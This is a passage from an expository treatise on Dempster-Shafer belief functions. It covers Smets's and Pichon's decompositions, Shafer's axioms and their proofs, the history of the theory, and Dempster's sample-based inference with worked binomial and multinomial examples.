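The first function's commonalities are at least as large as the second's in every row, so the conjecture implies that its internal conflict is no greater. Its internal conflict is in fact greater, because evidence for pairs lowers the commonalities without creating as much contradiction as evidence for single answers. The example does not affect Zhang's theorem, because the two functions give {a} different beliefs, 0.25 in one and 0.2 in the other.

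### Smets's negative evidence

Smets wanted to decompose functions such as the torn note's without changing the list of answers. In *The Canonical Decomposition of a Weighted Belief* (1995), he generalised the simple support function by giving mass 1 − w to the focus and w to Θ, and allowing w to exceed 1. When w is at most 1, this is an ordinary simple support function with support 1 − w and, in Shafer's sense, weight −ln w. When w is greater than 1, the focus has negative mass, so the result is not a belief function.

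Every belief function with positive mass on Θ has exactly one decomposition into such items, which Smets combines without rescaling. Denœux gives the formula for w(A). It multiplies together the commonalities of A and all the sets that contain A, with those that have an even number of extra answers in the denominator and those that have an odd number in the numerator. The torn note has Q({a, b}) = Q({b, c}) = 0.7, Q({b}) = 1 and Q(Θ) = 0.4, so

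- w({a, b}) = Q(Θ) / Q({a, b}) = 0.4 / 0.7 = 4/7, and the same for {b, c}
- w({b}) = Q({a, b}) × Q({b, c}) / (Q({b}) × Q(Θ)) = 0.49 / 0.4 = 1.225.

All the other values are 1, which means no evidence. To check the result, we combine the two ordinary items first and then combine them with the third, which has mass −0.225 on {b} and 1.225 on Θ.

| Set | Mass after the two ordinary items | Mass after the third item |
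|---|---|---|
| {b} | 9/49 | 1.225 × 9/49 − 0.225 = 0 |
| {a, b} | 12/49 | 1.225 × 12/49 = 0.3 |
| {b, c} | 12/49 | 1.225 × 12/49 = 0.3 |
| Θ | 16/49 | 1.225 × 16/49 = 0.4 |

The third item removes exactly the mass that the other two put on Tony. Smets interpreted such items as good reasons not to believe something, rather than reasons to believe its negation. In his example, set in 1980, someone reads a photocopied article saying that the economy of Ukalvia is doing well, and begins to believe it. A trusted friend then tells him that Ukalvia is in the Soviet Union and that the article comes from *Pravda*. If the reasons for and against believing the report balance, he returns to complete ignorance. If the reasons against are stronger, he is in what Smets called a debt of belief, and needs further support before he starts to believe the report.

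Withdrawing belief is sensible, but the debt is harder to accept. Suppose the value of w for the good economy is 1.25 after the friend's remark, and an independent and trustworthy observer then supports the same claim to degree 0.5. The combined w is 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, so belief is only 0.375. It is unclear why an untrustworthy newspaper article should weaken the testimony of someone who has nothing to do with it. If *Pravda*'s praise were a sign that the economy was bad, it would be ordinary evidence for the negation, and if it were worthless, the reader could set the article's reliability to zero.

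Smets also described an item with w above 1 as an instruction not to believe the focus, from a source with reliability 1/w. But as w increases, the item removes more belief, while its source would be less reliable. At w = 1, the source would be perfectly reliable, yet the item would change nothing. The support that the item cancels, 1 − 1/w, is a better measure, and for Tony it is 9/49.

Pichon (2017), in *Canonical Decomposition of Belief Functions Based on Teugels' Representation*, raised two further objections. First, in the model of partly reliable witnesses, w is the probability that a witness is unreliable, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Second, reasons not to believe rarely combine with ordinary evidence to give a belief function. If w({b}) for the torn note were 1.23 instead of 1.225, the mass on Tony would be about −0.004. A theory that accepted reasons not to believe as items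 of evidence would have to allow such results, and Pichon noted that nobody had developed one.

The values of w are useful even to someone who rejects this interpretation. Denœux used them to build a "cautious rule" for sources that may overlap. Dempster's rule multiplies the two sources' values of w for each focus, whereas the cautious rule keeps the smaller one. Counting Betty's testimony twice then leaves support at 0.9, as it should. But when Betty and Bill each pass on the gardener's word, with support of 0.9025 each, the cautious rule gives 0.9025 for both together, although the correct value is 0.948. Pichon showed that, for two simple items, the rule amounts to assuming complete dependence when they have the same focus and independence when their foci differ, but the content of two reports is a poor guide to whether their sources are connected.

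### Pichon's dependent witnesses

Pichon keeps ordinary probabilities and gives up independence instead. His decomposition has one witness for each answer, who says it is false. An answer remains possible exactly when its witness is unreliable, so its plausibility is the probability that its witness is unreliable. For the torn note, the witness who says "not Tony" is never reliable, and the other two are each reliable with probability 0.3.

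| "Not Dick" | "Not Smith" | Image | Probability | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | {Tony} | 0 | 0.09 |
| Reliable | Unreliable | {Tony, Smith} | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Unreliable | Reliable | {Tony, Dick} | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | Θ | 0.4 | 0.49 |

The two witnesses are dependent, with a covariance of 0.4 − 0.49 = −0.09, because the missing word cannot be both "big" and "bearded". Pichon's decomposition does not require anyone to withdraw a belief in Tony's guilt that the note never supported.

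The two decompositions agree when the witnesses are independent, as with Mrs Johnson, who in effect reports "not Smith", and the cashier, who in effect reports "not Dick". They are also related when the witnesses are dependent. Pichon showed that −ln w measures information about the witnesses' reliability. For Tony, Smets's value of 1.225 is 0.49 / 0.40, where 0.49 is the probability that both witnesses would be unreliable if they were independent and 0.40 is the actual probability that both are. A value above 1 here reflects negative dependence between the witnesses.

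Pichon's method works for every belief function, including ordinary probability distributions. For a fair coin, one witness says "not heads", another says "not tails", and exactly one of them is reliable. For a question with n answers, the decomposition needs n probabilities and 2ⁿ − n − 1 numbers for the dependencies among the witnesses, as many in total as the belief function itself.

Pichon's decomposition always works because each combination of reliable witnesses leaves a different set of answers, and the combination is given the mass of that set. The decomposition re-expresses the masses using a fixed set of witnesses, so the result is not always simpler than the original evidence. If one witness names Tony and is reliable with probability 0.5, Shafer's decomposition gives back that one witness. Pichon's gives two witnesses, who say "not Dick" and "not Smith" and are either both reliable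 or both unreliable.

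## Shafer's axioms and which belief functions come from a mapping

To decompose a belief function, we start from its numbers and ask what evidence could have produced them, so we need a way to recognise a belief function without knowing its source. Andrei Kolmogorov had based probability theory on a few axioms about numbers attached to sets, and Shafer wanted degrees of belief to have the same mathematical independence. Dempster wrote in 1967 that he had not tried to find axioms for his lower probabilities, but his paper contained some inequalities that they satisfy, and Shafer turned these into axioms.

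### The three axioms

A belief function gives every proposition about Θ a number between 0 and 1 such that

1. Bel(∅) = 0
2. Bel(Θ) = 1
3. for any number of propositions A₁, …, Aₙ, Bel(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) is at least the sum of the beliefs in the single propositions, minus the sum of the beliefs in the intersections of two, plus the sum of the beliefs in the intersections of three, and so on with alternating signs.

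The sum in the third axiom is the inclusion-exclusion formula of ordinary probability, where the two sides are equal. For two propositions, P(A) + P(B) counts the overlap twice, so we subtract P(A ∩ B) once. Belief functions only need to satisfy an inequality:

Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A ∩ B).

If B is not-A, this becomes Bel(A) + Bel(not-A) ≤ 1. For three propositions, the axiom is

Bel(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) + Bel(C) − Bel(A ∩ B) − Bel(A ∩ C) − Bel(B ∩ C) + Bel(A ∩ B ∩ C).

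In the army camp, the three soldiers have the images {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {1}, with probability 1/3 each. Belief in {1} is 1/3 and belief in {2} is 0, but belief in {1, 2} is 2/3. The extra 1/3 comes from soldier 1. For the three propositions {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the right side of the inequality is 2/3 + 1/3 + 0 − (1/3 + 0 + 0) + 0 = 2/3, but their union is Θ, which has belief 1. The extra 1/3 here comes from soldier 2, who may go anywhere and so establishes none of the three propositions.

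Shafer's intuition for the axiom came partly from the nineteenth-century logician William Donkin, who wrote that the theory of probabilities concerns how we should distribute our belief. Shafer took this literally but allowed a portion of belief to stay with a group of answers. A portion that supports A or supports B also supports A ∪ B, and other portions may support A ∪ B without supporting either one alone.

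### Why every source satisfies the axioms

If we remove the states with an empty image from any source and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, every remaining image is a nonempty subset of Θ. The first two axioms, Bel(∅) = 0 and Bel(Θ) = 1, therefore hold.

For the third axiom, we count how often the probability of a single state x appears on the right side. Suppose the image of x lies inside exactly k of the n propositions. It lies inside an intersection exactly when it lies inside every proposition in that intersection. We therefore add the probability of x once for each of the k propositions, subtract it once for each pair of them, add it once for each triple, and so on. With k = 3, the count is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The count is 1 for every k above 0, because a set of k propositions has as many subsets of even size as of odd size, and the count leaves out only the empty subset,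 which has even size. If k = 0, the state contributes nothing.

The right side is therefore the probability that the image lies inside at least one of the propositions. Every such image also lies inside their union, so the left side is at least as large. The difference is the probability that the image lies inside the union but inside none of the propositions.

### Recovering the masses and building a source

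The converse also holds when Θ is finite. We can recover the masses from the beliefs with the formula

m(A) = Σ (−1)^|A−B| Bel(B), summed over all subsets B of A,

where |A−B| is the number of answers in A that are not in B. A subset gets a plus sign if it leaves out an even number of answers and a minus sign if it leaves out an odd number. The following table applies the formula to the camp.

| Proposition A | Bel(A) | Calculation of m(A) | m(A) |
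|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 2/3 | 2/3 − 1/3 − 0 | 1/3 |
| {1, 3} | 1/3 | 1/3 − 1/3 − 0 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Θ | 1 | 1 − (2/3 + 1/3 + 0) + (1/3 + 0 + 0) | 1/3 |

Dempster had already used this formula in 1967. Shafer showed that his axioms guarantee a proper list of masses. We can prove this in three steps.

First, no mass is negative. For a single answer, the mass equals the belief, which is at least 0. If A has two or more answers, we apply the third axiom to the propositions we get by removing one answer from A at a time. Their union is A, and intersecting several of them gives A with several answers removed. By the axiom, Bel(A) is at least as large as an alternating sum of the beliefs in the smaller subsets of A. Subtracting that sum from both sides gives m(A) ≥ 0.

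Next, the masses of the subsets of A add up to Bel(A). When we write out each mass by the formula, Bel(C) appears once for every B that contains C and lies inside A. Its sign is plus if B has an even number of answers more than C, and minus if it has an odd number more. If C is smaller than A, the plus and minus terms are equal in number and cancel, so only Bel(A) remains.

Finally, this result with A = Θ shows that the masses add up to 1, and the first axiom gives m(∅) = 0.

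As with any list of masses, we can build a source whose states are the focal sets. So for a finite question, the functions that satisfy Shafer's axioms are exactly those that come from a multivalued mapping. The proof also shows that for a question with n answers, we need to check the third axiom only for up to n propositions, because no mass calculation uses more.

### One belief function, many sources

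The beliefs determine the masses but not the source. For example, support of 0.99 for the fallen limb can come from Betty and Bill, each reliable with probability 0.9, or from a single witness who is reliable with probability 0.99.

The difference matters if we later learn something about a state. Suppose we learn that Bill was abroad and made up his report. In the source with two witnesses, we keep only the pairs of states in which Bill is unreliable, with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01, and support returns to 0.9. The source with one witness has no state that records Bill's reliability, so we can't make this correction from the masses 0.99 and 0.01 alone.

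### Dempster's counterexample

Some reasonable systems of lower probabilities come from no source. Dempster's example has three possible answers, with a lower probability of 0 for each single answer and 1/2 for each pair. These bounds arise when we draw a ball at random from an urn, knowing only that each ball is red, green or blue and that no colour makes up more than half of them. The probability of red could be 0, but the probability of red or green is at least 1/2, because the probability of blue cannot exceed 1/2. For each bound, some permitted mixture of colours attains it, so the system is coherent.

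If we try to recover masses from these numbers, each single colour gets 0, each pair gets 1/2, and Θ gets

1 − 3 × 1/2 + 3 × 0 = −1/2.

No state can have negative probability. We can also see the impossibility directly. With no belief in any single colour, the states that establish "red or green" must have exactly that pair as their image, and likewise for the other two pairs. These three groups of states would be disjoint and have probability 1/2 each, which adds up to 3/2. The closest symmetric source gives each pair a mass of 1/3. Its plausibility for each colour is 2/3, so it no longer tells us that no colour has probability above 1/2.

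The example also shows why the axiom has to cover more than two propositions. For "red or green" and "green or blue", the two sides of the inequality are equal, since 1 = 1/2 + 1/2 − 0. The inequality fails only when we include "red or blue", which raises the right side to 3/2. Yager and Liu describe a general criterion of Alain Chateauneuf and Jean-Yves Jaffray. The inequality for two propositions holds as long as, for every pair of answers and every set A containing it, the masses on the sets that contain the pair and lie within A add up to at least 0. The example meets this condition because the 1/2 on each pair and the −1/2 on Θ add up to 0.

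Dempster proved the two-proposition inequality for every source but did not know whether it could fail for other systems that set limits on the probabilities of events. It can fail for two fair coins that may be connected by a hidden mechanism. "The first lands heads" and "the second lands heads" each have probability 1/2. The lower probability of "at least one lands heads" is 1/2, which occurs if the coins always match, and the lower probability of "both land heads" is 0, which occurs if they always differ. These add up to 1/2, but the inequality requires at least 1.

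Dempster conceded that excluding such systems might seem undesirable to anyone who treats probabilities as a guide to betting. He accepted the restriction because deriving all the numbers from a single source probability gave him his rules for conditioning and combining, which he thought the most attractive feature of his approach. The urn shows a real limit, since what we know about it is clear and consistent. But its bounds come from a fact about the proportions of the colours, not from evidence that might or might not establish an answer. If we ask about the proportions instead, the same knowledge is an ordinary belief function, with mass 1 on the set of mixtures in which no colour exceeds half.

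### Infinite questions

When there are infinitely many possible answers, the masses may contain no information. Suppose we draw a number r uniformly between 0 and 1, and all we learn from r is that the unknown quantity lies within r of zero. Each value of r gives a different interval, and each interval has probability 0, so every mass is 0. But the belief that the quantity lies within 0.4 of zero is 0.4, the probability that r is at most 0.4.

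One solution is to treat the image as a random set and work with its probability distribution. In *On Random Sets and Belief Functions* (1978), which Yager and Liu reprint, Hung Nguyen defined probabilities for collections of subsets rather than for each subset alone. Belief in A is then the probability that the random set belongs to the collection of all subsets of A. When a question has finitely many possible answers, this distribution is the same as the masses. Nguyen's example with infinitely many answers uses nested sets like the intervals above. His approach requires a technical condition on the mapping to ensure that the relevant sets of states have probabilities.

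Shafer had taken a different route in his dissertation, *Allocations of Probability* (1973). An allocation of probability assigns to each proposition the portion of one's total belief that supports it. Every allocation must satisfy three conditions:

- ∅ gets nothing
- Θ gets everything
- A ∩ B gets exactly what A and B have in common.

In a source, the portion for A is In(A), the set of states that establish A. An allocation goes from propositions to portions of probability, whereas Dempster's mapping goes from states to sets of answers. Shafer proved in *Allocations of Probability* (1979) that every function satisfying the axioms has an allocation, even for a question with infinitely many possible answers.

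Gustave Choquet had studied the same inequalities in 1953 in his theory of capacities, under the name "monotone of order infinity", and his results imply Shafer's theorem. In the finite case, the simplest belief functions each give belief 1 to every proposition that contains some fixed set B, and belief 0 to all others. Every belief function is a weighted average of these, and the weight of each is the mass of its set B. Choquet's theorem extends the averaging to infinite questions, with a probability distribution in place of the list of weights.

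In the infinite case, however, a function with only the values 0 and 1 need not be determined by a fixed set B. Suppose the unknown answer is a positive whole number, and let belief be 1 for every proposition that includes all numbers from some point onwards and 0 for every other. This function satisfies all three axioms. If it came from a multivalued mapping with an ordinary probability distribution, the image would contain only numbers above 10 with probability 1, only numbers above 100 with probability 1, and so on for every limit. With probability 1 it would then contain only numbers above every limit. No such numbers exist, so the image would be empty. The function therefore cannot come from such a mapping, although it has an allocation.

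Shafer studied two further conditions that exclude such cases. Continuity requires that, as a sequence of propositions shrinks, the beliefs approach the belief in their common part. In the example the beliefs stay at 1, but the common part is empty and has belief 0. A stronger condition, condensability, requires every proposition to have finite subsets with plausibilities arbitrarily close to its own. In *Allocations of Probability*, Shafer considered continuity enough for beliefs that come from theoretical knowledge, such as knowledge of objective chances, and condensability appropriate for empirical knowledge. Nguyen proved that sources satisfying his technical condition are always condensable if the possible answers can be listed in a sequence. But a uniform distribution over an interval is not condensable, because every finite set of points has plausibility 0. Condensability therefore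 excludes some of the most familiar distributions in statistics as descriptions of empirical evidence. This fits Shafer's view that exact chances are idealisations, but a statistician who doesn't share that view is unlikely to accept the restriction.

A couple of years after defending his dissertation, Shafer discovered that Choquet's student André Revuz had long before published the theorem that Shafer considered the dissertation's most important result. Shafer generalised the theorem and published the generalisation in the *Annals of Probability* in 1979. The journal declined the second half of the dissertation, which treated Dempster's rule with the same generality, because its editor expected too few readers to be interested.

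### What the 1976 book kept and what it changed

*A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* kept Dempster's calculus, including the relation between the lower and upper numbers, conditioning, commonalities and the rule of combination. In the preface, Shafer described the book as a reinterpretation that takes Dempster's lower probabilities to be degrees of belief, treats the rule for combining them as fundamental, and drops the idea that they are lower bounds over a class of Bayesian probabilities.

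Shafer's definitions no longer include the mapping, and a reader can learn the whole theory without encountering a state. Yager and Liu describe the change as a reduction from four ingredients to two. Dempster used a state space, a source probability, a mapping and a question space, while Shafer used only a question space and masses assigned directly to its subsets.

Shafer also left out Dempster's statistical models and restricted the book to finite questions, because the conjecture about weights of evidence concerned only finite questions and did not involve sampling. To complete the book, he added a simpler method of statistical inference, which converts likelihoods into belief functions with nested focal sets.

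Two bodies of evidence can have the same masses whether or not they are independent, so without the mapping, Shafer could only require informally that they be distinct. When Betty and Bill both rely on the gardener, we need to look at the states to see that he appears in both sources.

### How the mapping came back

Shafer reintroduced the mapping a few years later to explain what his numbers measured. At Stanford in 1978 and 1979, the psychologists David Krantz and Amos Tversky, who had helped develop the theory of measurement, asked him what scale he was using. A Bayesian can compare the strength of evidence with the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn of known composition, and belief functions seemed to need a similar standard. In *Constructive Probability* (1981), Shafer proposed comparing evidence to messages in a randomly chosen code, where the codes are the states of the source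 and each decoded message is an image. Because the source was now a standard of comparison, a person could use it even when the actual evidence involved no random choice.

Jürg Kohlas and Paul-André Monney made the source the basic object of their theory of hints. A hint consists of Dempster's four ingredients. Its states are the possible interpretations of a piece of information, exactly one of which is correct, and each interpretation limits the answer to some set. The degree of support for a proposition is the probability that the correct interpretation implies it. Kohlas and Monney (1995), in *Combining Hints*, combine two hints by pairing their interpretations and conditioning the probabilities on the pairs whose members do not contradict each other, which is Dempster's rule. Because the belief function is derived from the hint, Betty and Bill together remain a different hint from a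 single witness with reliability 0.99, even though both give the same belief function.

In Smets's transferable belief model, by contrast, a mass is a part of someone's belief and needs no underlying probability distribution over states. Smets distinguished this model from Dempster's, the hint model and interpretations based on lower probabilities. He blamed most of the confusion in the literature on calling them all "Dempster-Shafer theory".

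For finite questions, these theories allow the same belief functions, since the focal sets can always serve as the states of a source. Even Smets's mass on the empty set corresponds to a source that keeps the states with no possible answer. The theories differ on whether the states represent anything real. Betty's states are real, because she is either reliable or not, and we can look for evidence about which. But a doctor might give mass 0.3 to "flu or a cold" after years of practice without being able to name any states with a total probability of 0.3. A source built from the focal sets would then only restate her judgement. Smets's model fits her case more naturally, but its combination rule needs a justification that doesn't rely on a product of probabilities, and it has no states to examine when she wants to know whether a colleague's opinion is independent of her own.

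In their joint foreword to the volume edited by Yager and Liu, Dempster and Shafer mentioned Smets among those who had tried to separate the theory from probability, but they thought it best to regard the theory "as a way of using probability".

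## Dempster's original use: inference from a sample

Dempster built his construction to draw conclusions about a population from a sample. For example, a pollster asks n randomly chosen people a yes-or-no question and wants to know p, the share of the population who would say yes. A Bayesian needs a prior distribution for p, but Dempster wanted to assume only the probabilities of the random drawing, which hardly anyone disputes.

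In his 1966 paper, which Yager and Liu reprint, Dempster gave each member of the population an unseen number a. These numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person says yes exactly when a ≤ p. A person chosen at random therefore has a uniformly distributed a and, for any given p, says yes with probability p. The unseen numbers form the state space, the uniform distribution is the source probability, and the possible values of p form the question space.

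### From one answer to ten

Suppose one person says yes. Her number is no larger than p, so p can be anything from a upwards:

Γ(a) = [a, 1].

This image lies inside the proposition "p is at least t" when a is at least t, which has probability 1 − t. Every image contains the value 1, so nothing counts against a high p. Therefore

Bel(p ≥ t) = 1 − t and Pl(p ≥ t) = 1.

One yes gives belief 0.5 that at least half the population would say yes, but only 0.1 that at least nine in ten would. A person who says no has a number a above p, so her image is [0, a). By the same reasoning, a no supports low values of p.

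With more people, each answer is a separate source, and Dempster's rule intersects the sources' images. The value of p must be at least as large as every yes-sayer's number and smaller than every no-sayer's. If two yes-sayers have 0.2 and 0.6 and a no-sayer has 0.7, then p lies between 0.6 and 0.7. If the no-sayer has 0.4 instead, no value of p fits, and the rescaling removes this set of numbers.

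Let T be the number of yes answers among n. A set of unseen numbers is consistent with the answers exactly when the T smallest belong to the T people who said yes. Every assignment of the numbers to people is equally likely, so the probability that a set is consistent is 1 / C(n, T), where C(n, T) is the number of ways to choose T people from n. For 7 yes answers out of 10, that is 1/120.

The conflict is therefore 119/120, but nothing is wrong with the sample. In *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, Dempster (2007) called this kind of conflict good, because it comes only from ruling out logically impossible combinations. He added that Bayesian inference typically also has a conflict near 1 when written as a combination of sources.

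Knowing who holds which number does not change the probabilities of the sorted values, so after the rescaling p lies between the seventh and eighth smallest of ten uniform numbers. If the seventh smallest is at least 0.5, then p must be too. This happens when at most six of the ten numbers fall below 0.5, which has probability 848/1024, or 0.828. If the eighth smallest is at least 0.5, then p can be too, and the probability of this is 968/1024, or 0.945.

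| Proposition, after 7 yes answers in 10 | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| p is at least 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.945 |
| p is between 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.759 | 0.933 |
| p is exactly 0.7 | 0 | 0.267 |
| The next person says yes | 0.636 | 0.727 |

The plausibility that p is at most 0.5 is 1 − 0.828 = 0.172. This is also the chance of seven or more yes answers if p were exactly 0.5, which statisticians report as the p-value of an exact one-sided test. Chuanhai Liu (2026) points out in *Inferential Models* that the plausibility equals the p-value for every proposition of this form.

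The last row of the table comes from counting gaps. The ten numbers cut the line from 0 to 1 into eleven gaps, and the next person's number is equally likely to fall in any of them. In the seven lowest gaps she must say yes, in the three highest she must say no, and in the gap that contains p she could say either. In general, the belief that the next person says yes is T/(n + 1) and the plausibility is (T + 1)/(n + 1). Here they are 7/11 and 8/11. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on p gets 8/12, which lies between the two.

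### Likelihood and large samples

A single value v fits the sample when exactly T of the unseen numbers are at or below it. Its plausibility is therefore

Pl(p = v) = C(n, T) × v^T × (1 − v)^(n−T),

which is the ordinary binomial likelihood of v, the probability of T yes answers if v were the true share. For 7 in 10 it is 0.267 at 0.7, 0.117 at 0.5 and 0.009 at 0.3. Belief in any single value is 0, because every surviving image is a whole interval. The same set of unseen numbers makes many values of p possible at once, and this overlap is what keeps belief and plausibility apart.

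The gap between plausibility and belief shrinks as the sample grows. For the proposition that p is at least t, the gap equals the likelihood of t. If 70% of the sample say yes, the gap at t = 0.7 is 0.267 for 10 people, 0.087 for 100 and 0.028 for 1,000. Dempster proved that the gap falls at least as fast as 1/√n, and that belief and plausibility both approach the probability given by the normal distribution that a Bayesian reaches from any well-behaved prior. His method therefore differs from the Bayesian one only when the sample is small enough for the prior to matter.

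### Adding what one already knows

A prior distribution for p counts as one more source, and the result agrees with Bayes' theorem because the plausibility the sample gives each value of p is that value's likelihood. For example, if p is either 0.5 or 0.7, with prior probability 1/2 each, seven yes answers in ten give 0.7 a probability of 0.267 / (0.267 + 0.117) = 0.695.

Prior information about p need not be a full distribution to be combined with the sample. Dempster (1968), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Generated by a Random Closed Interval*, used inference about p to show how flexibly prior information can enter. Suppose an informant whom we think reliable with probability 0.8 tells us that at least half the population would say yes. Her report is a simple support function with focus [0.5, 1]. Combined with the sample, it raises the belief that p is at least 0.5 from 0.828 to 0.964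 and the plausibility from 0.945 to 0.989. A Bayesian would first have to turn her report into a full distribution over p.

The method can also handle as many unknowns as observations. In *A Generalization of Bayesian Inference*, Dempster considered seven trials with the results no, no, yes, yes, no, yes, yes. Each trial has its own chance of a yes, and the only assumption is that these chances either never fall or never rise. The seven unseen numbers, one for each trial, can come in 5,040 orders. A rising sequence of chances requires only that the number for the fifth trial, a no, exceed those for the third and fourth, both yeses. This holds in a third of the orders, or 1,680. A falling sequence is possible in 176 orders. Both counts include the 144 orders that allow a constant sequence, so 1,712 orders remain possible in total. The plausibility that the chances never rise is therefore 176/1,712,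 or 0.103. Dempster concluded that the evidence for an increase was not compelling.

### More than two categories

For three categories, such as red, white and blue balls in an urn, Dempster replaced the line from 0 to 1 with a triangle that has one corner for each colour. Each ball has an unseen point, and these points are spread evenly over the triangle. The unknown proportions of the colours are also represented by a point in the triangle, and lines from this point to the corners divide the triangle into three parts. The part opposite the red corner covers a fraction of the area equal to the proportion of red balls, and a ball is red when its unseen point falls in that part. With more categories, the triangle becomes a simplex, its counterpart in higher dimensions.

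Each drawn ball restricts the proportions to a region, and several balls restrict them to the overlap of their regions. With three colours, this overlap is either empty or a polygon with three to six sides. It is nonempty with probability n₁! n₂! n₃! / n!, where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the counts. For two red balls, one white and one blue, this probability is 1/12. The belief that at least half the balls are red is then 3/16, and the plausibility is 11/16.

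If we record the same four balls only as red or not red, the belief rises to 5/16 and the plausibility stays at 11/16. Jacob, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *A Gibbs sampler for a class of random convex polytopes*, show that even adding a category with no observations changes the result. They compare counts of 4 and 3 with counts of 4, 3 and 0. By Dempster's formulas, the belief that the first category makes up at least half is 0.5 in the first case and 0.363 in the second. With eight empty categories it would be 0.018. Inferences about the ratio of the first two categories stay the same.

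This is awkward for a theory whose treatment of complete ignorance does not depend on how one lists the answers. Dempster defended it with what he called an uncertainty principle. The more detail an investigator records about each person, the less a sample of fixed size can establish about any one feature of the population. If a questionnaire sorts 1,000 people into a million categories, he argued, it would be foolhardy to trust the sample about an arbitrary one of the huge number of features these categories define. That is a reasonable warning against searching data for patterns, but it is less convincing for the counts 4, 3 and 0, where the investigator has lengthened the list without learning anything more about anyone.

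### A link that no data can check

The main objection is that the beliefs depend on the link between the unseen numbers and the answers, and we cannot use observations to tell which link is right. Any link reproduces the probabilities of the data as long as the right share of unseen numbers leads to each answer. Suppose the three categories are "small", "medium" and "large", and we have one observation, "small". Dempster's triangle gives belief 1/4 that at least half the population is small. He also proposed a link for ordered categories, which cuts the line from 0 to 1 into three consecutive stretches with lengths equal to the proportions. This link gives belief 1/2. If the observation is "medium" instead, the triangle gives belief 1/4 that at least half is medium, and the line gives 0, because the middle stretch can be as short as we like and still contain the unseen number.

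Dempster conceded that the links were somewhat arbitrary conceptual devices, "not regarded as empirically checkable even in principle". He replied that confidence intervals are widely used even though statisticians often have several procedures for the same question and no settled theory for choosing among them. He preferred the triangle because it treats all categories alike and because he knew of no alternative as simple. He compared himself to Bayes, who he thought must have chosen a uniform prior because nothing more attractive came to mind.

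The comparison weakens the claim that the method needs no prior. The analyst no longer chooses a distribution for the unknown proportions but must choose a link instead, and that choice matters most in small samples with many categories, where a method without priors would be most useful. The objection is weaker for yes-or-no questions, because the line and the simplex then give the same model. Cuzzolin (2026) still counts the link among the basic weaknesses of the whole approach, because it is unobservable and the statistical model does not determine it.

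### Computing the regions

The method was also hard to use with several categories. Persi Diaconis recalls that in 1971, when he was a new graduate student at Harvard, Dempster suggested that he look for ways to compute the bounds as a thesis topic, and that it did not work out. Dempster had found the distributions of the region's extreme corners, which are enough to answer questions about one proportion at a time, but most other questions depend on the whole region.

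Jacob and three co-authors, one of them Dempster, solved this with a program that draws random regions. Each observed red ball puts a ceiling on the ratio of blue to red, and each blue ball puts one on the ratio of red to blue. If blue is at most 0.5 times red and red is at most 1.5 times blue, the product of the ceilings is 0.75, below 1, so no proportions fit. They proved that a region is nonempty exactly when the product of the ceilings around every loop of categories, such as red to blue and back to red, is at least 1. The program uses this condition to find where it can redraw the unseen points of one category while holding the others fixed. It repeats this for each category in turn, and the distribution of the regions it draws approaches the correct one.

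They applied it to people who fell onto the tracks of the London Underground. Of 21 who fell at stations without a drainage pit between the rails, 5 survived, and of 32 who fell at stations with one, 18 survived. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.02, and a Bayesian analysis gives a probability of 0.99 that pits are positively associated with survival. The new program also computes belief and plausibility for this claim as incidents are added one at a time. The gap between belief and plausibility narrows overall, though not with every incident.

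Diaconis and Wang (2021), in *Discussion of 'A Gibbs sampler for a class of random convex polytopes'*, worked out exactly how fast the program converges when there are two categories. With counts of 7 and 3, each round multiplies the remaining error by 7/8 × 3/4, or about 0.66. They asked whether the program could ever handle their own problem of testing from 100 shuffles whether a deck of 52 cards is well mixed, where each possible order of the deck is a category.

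They also asked whether the uniform distribution on the simplex is essential, since such distributions behave strangely in high dimensions. If balls drop into 365 equally likely boxes, about 2,287 balls give an even chance of filling every box. If the boxes' probabilities are themselves drawn from a uniform distribution on the simplex, it takes 191,844 balls. In this example the uniform distribution is a Bayesian prior on the proportions, whereas Dempster's applies to the unseen points. Still, the example suggests that a uniform distribution may be a stronger assumption than it sounds when there are many categories.

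### Demanding correct error rates

Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu kept the unseen numbers but added a requirement. In their inferential models, a true proposition may receive a plausibility of α or less in at most a fraction α of repeated samples. Dempster's plausibilities meet this requirement for propositions such as "p is at most t", where they equal exact p-values, but not for single values of p. If p is really 0.7, the plausibility of 0.7 is never above 0.267 in a sample of ten people, or above 0.028 in a sample of a thousand. Rejecting every value with plausibility below 0.05 would therefore always reject the true value in the larger sample.

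The remedy is to predict the unseen number less precisely. For yes-or-no data, Liu uses one uniform number u for the whole count instead of one for each person. After 7 yes answers in 10, a value of p fits u if u lies between the probabilities, under that p, of at most six and at most seven yes answers. Dempster would continue to treat u as a uniform draw after seeing the data. An inferential model instead predicts u with a random set, for example the interval between a uniform draw v and 1 − v, and counts p as possible if it fits any number in the set.

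| After 7 yes answers in 10 | Dempster: belief, plausibility | Inferential model: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| p is exactly 0.7 | 0, 0.267 | 0, 1 |
| p is exactly 0.5 | 0, 0.117 | 0, 0.344 |
| p is at least 0.5 | 0.828, 0.945 | 0.656, 1 |

Guaranteeing error rates widens the gap. Liu thinks the guarantee is worth it because routinely overconfident numbers cannot serve as scientific evidence. Cuzzolin objects that the random set is yet another structure with no link to anything observable. The guarantee weakens this objection because it holds for every random set that passes the calibration test.

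Liu also describes an alternative to rescaling for cases where some of the random sets used for prediction fit no permitted value of the unknown. Dempster's rule would discard those sets, but Liu's "elastic" sets stretch just far enough to reach a permitted value. This keeps the error rates correct and typically gives sharper conclusions. In his example, a well-known set of results from coaching programmes at eight schools, the unknown is how much the programmes' true effects vary. With the average effect fixed at 8 points, 57.6% of the random sets fit no possible amount of variation.

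### Likelihood without unseen numbers

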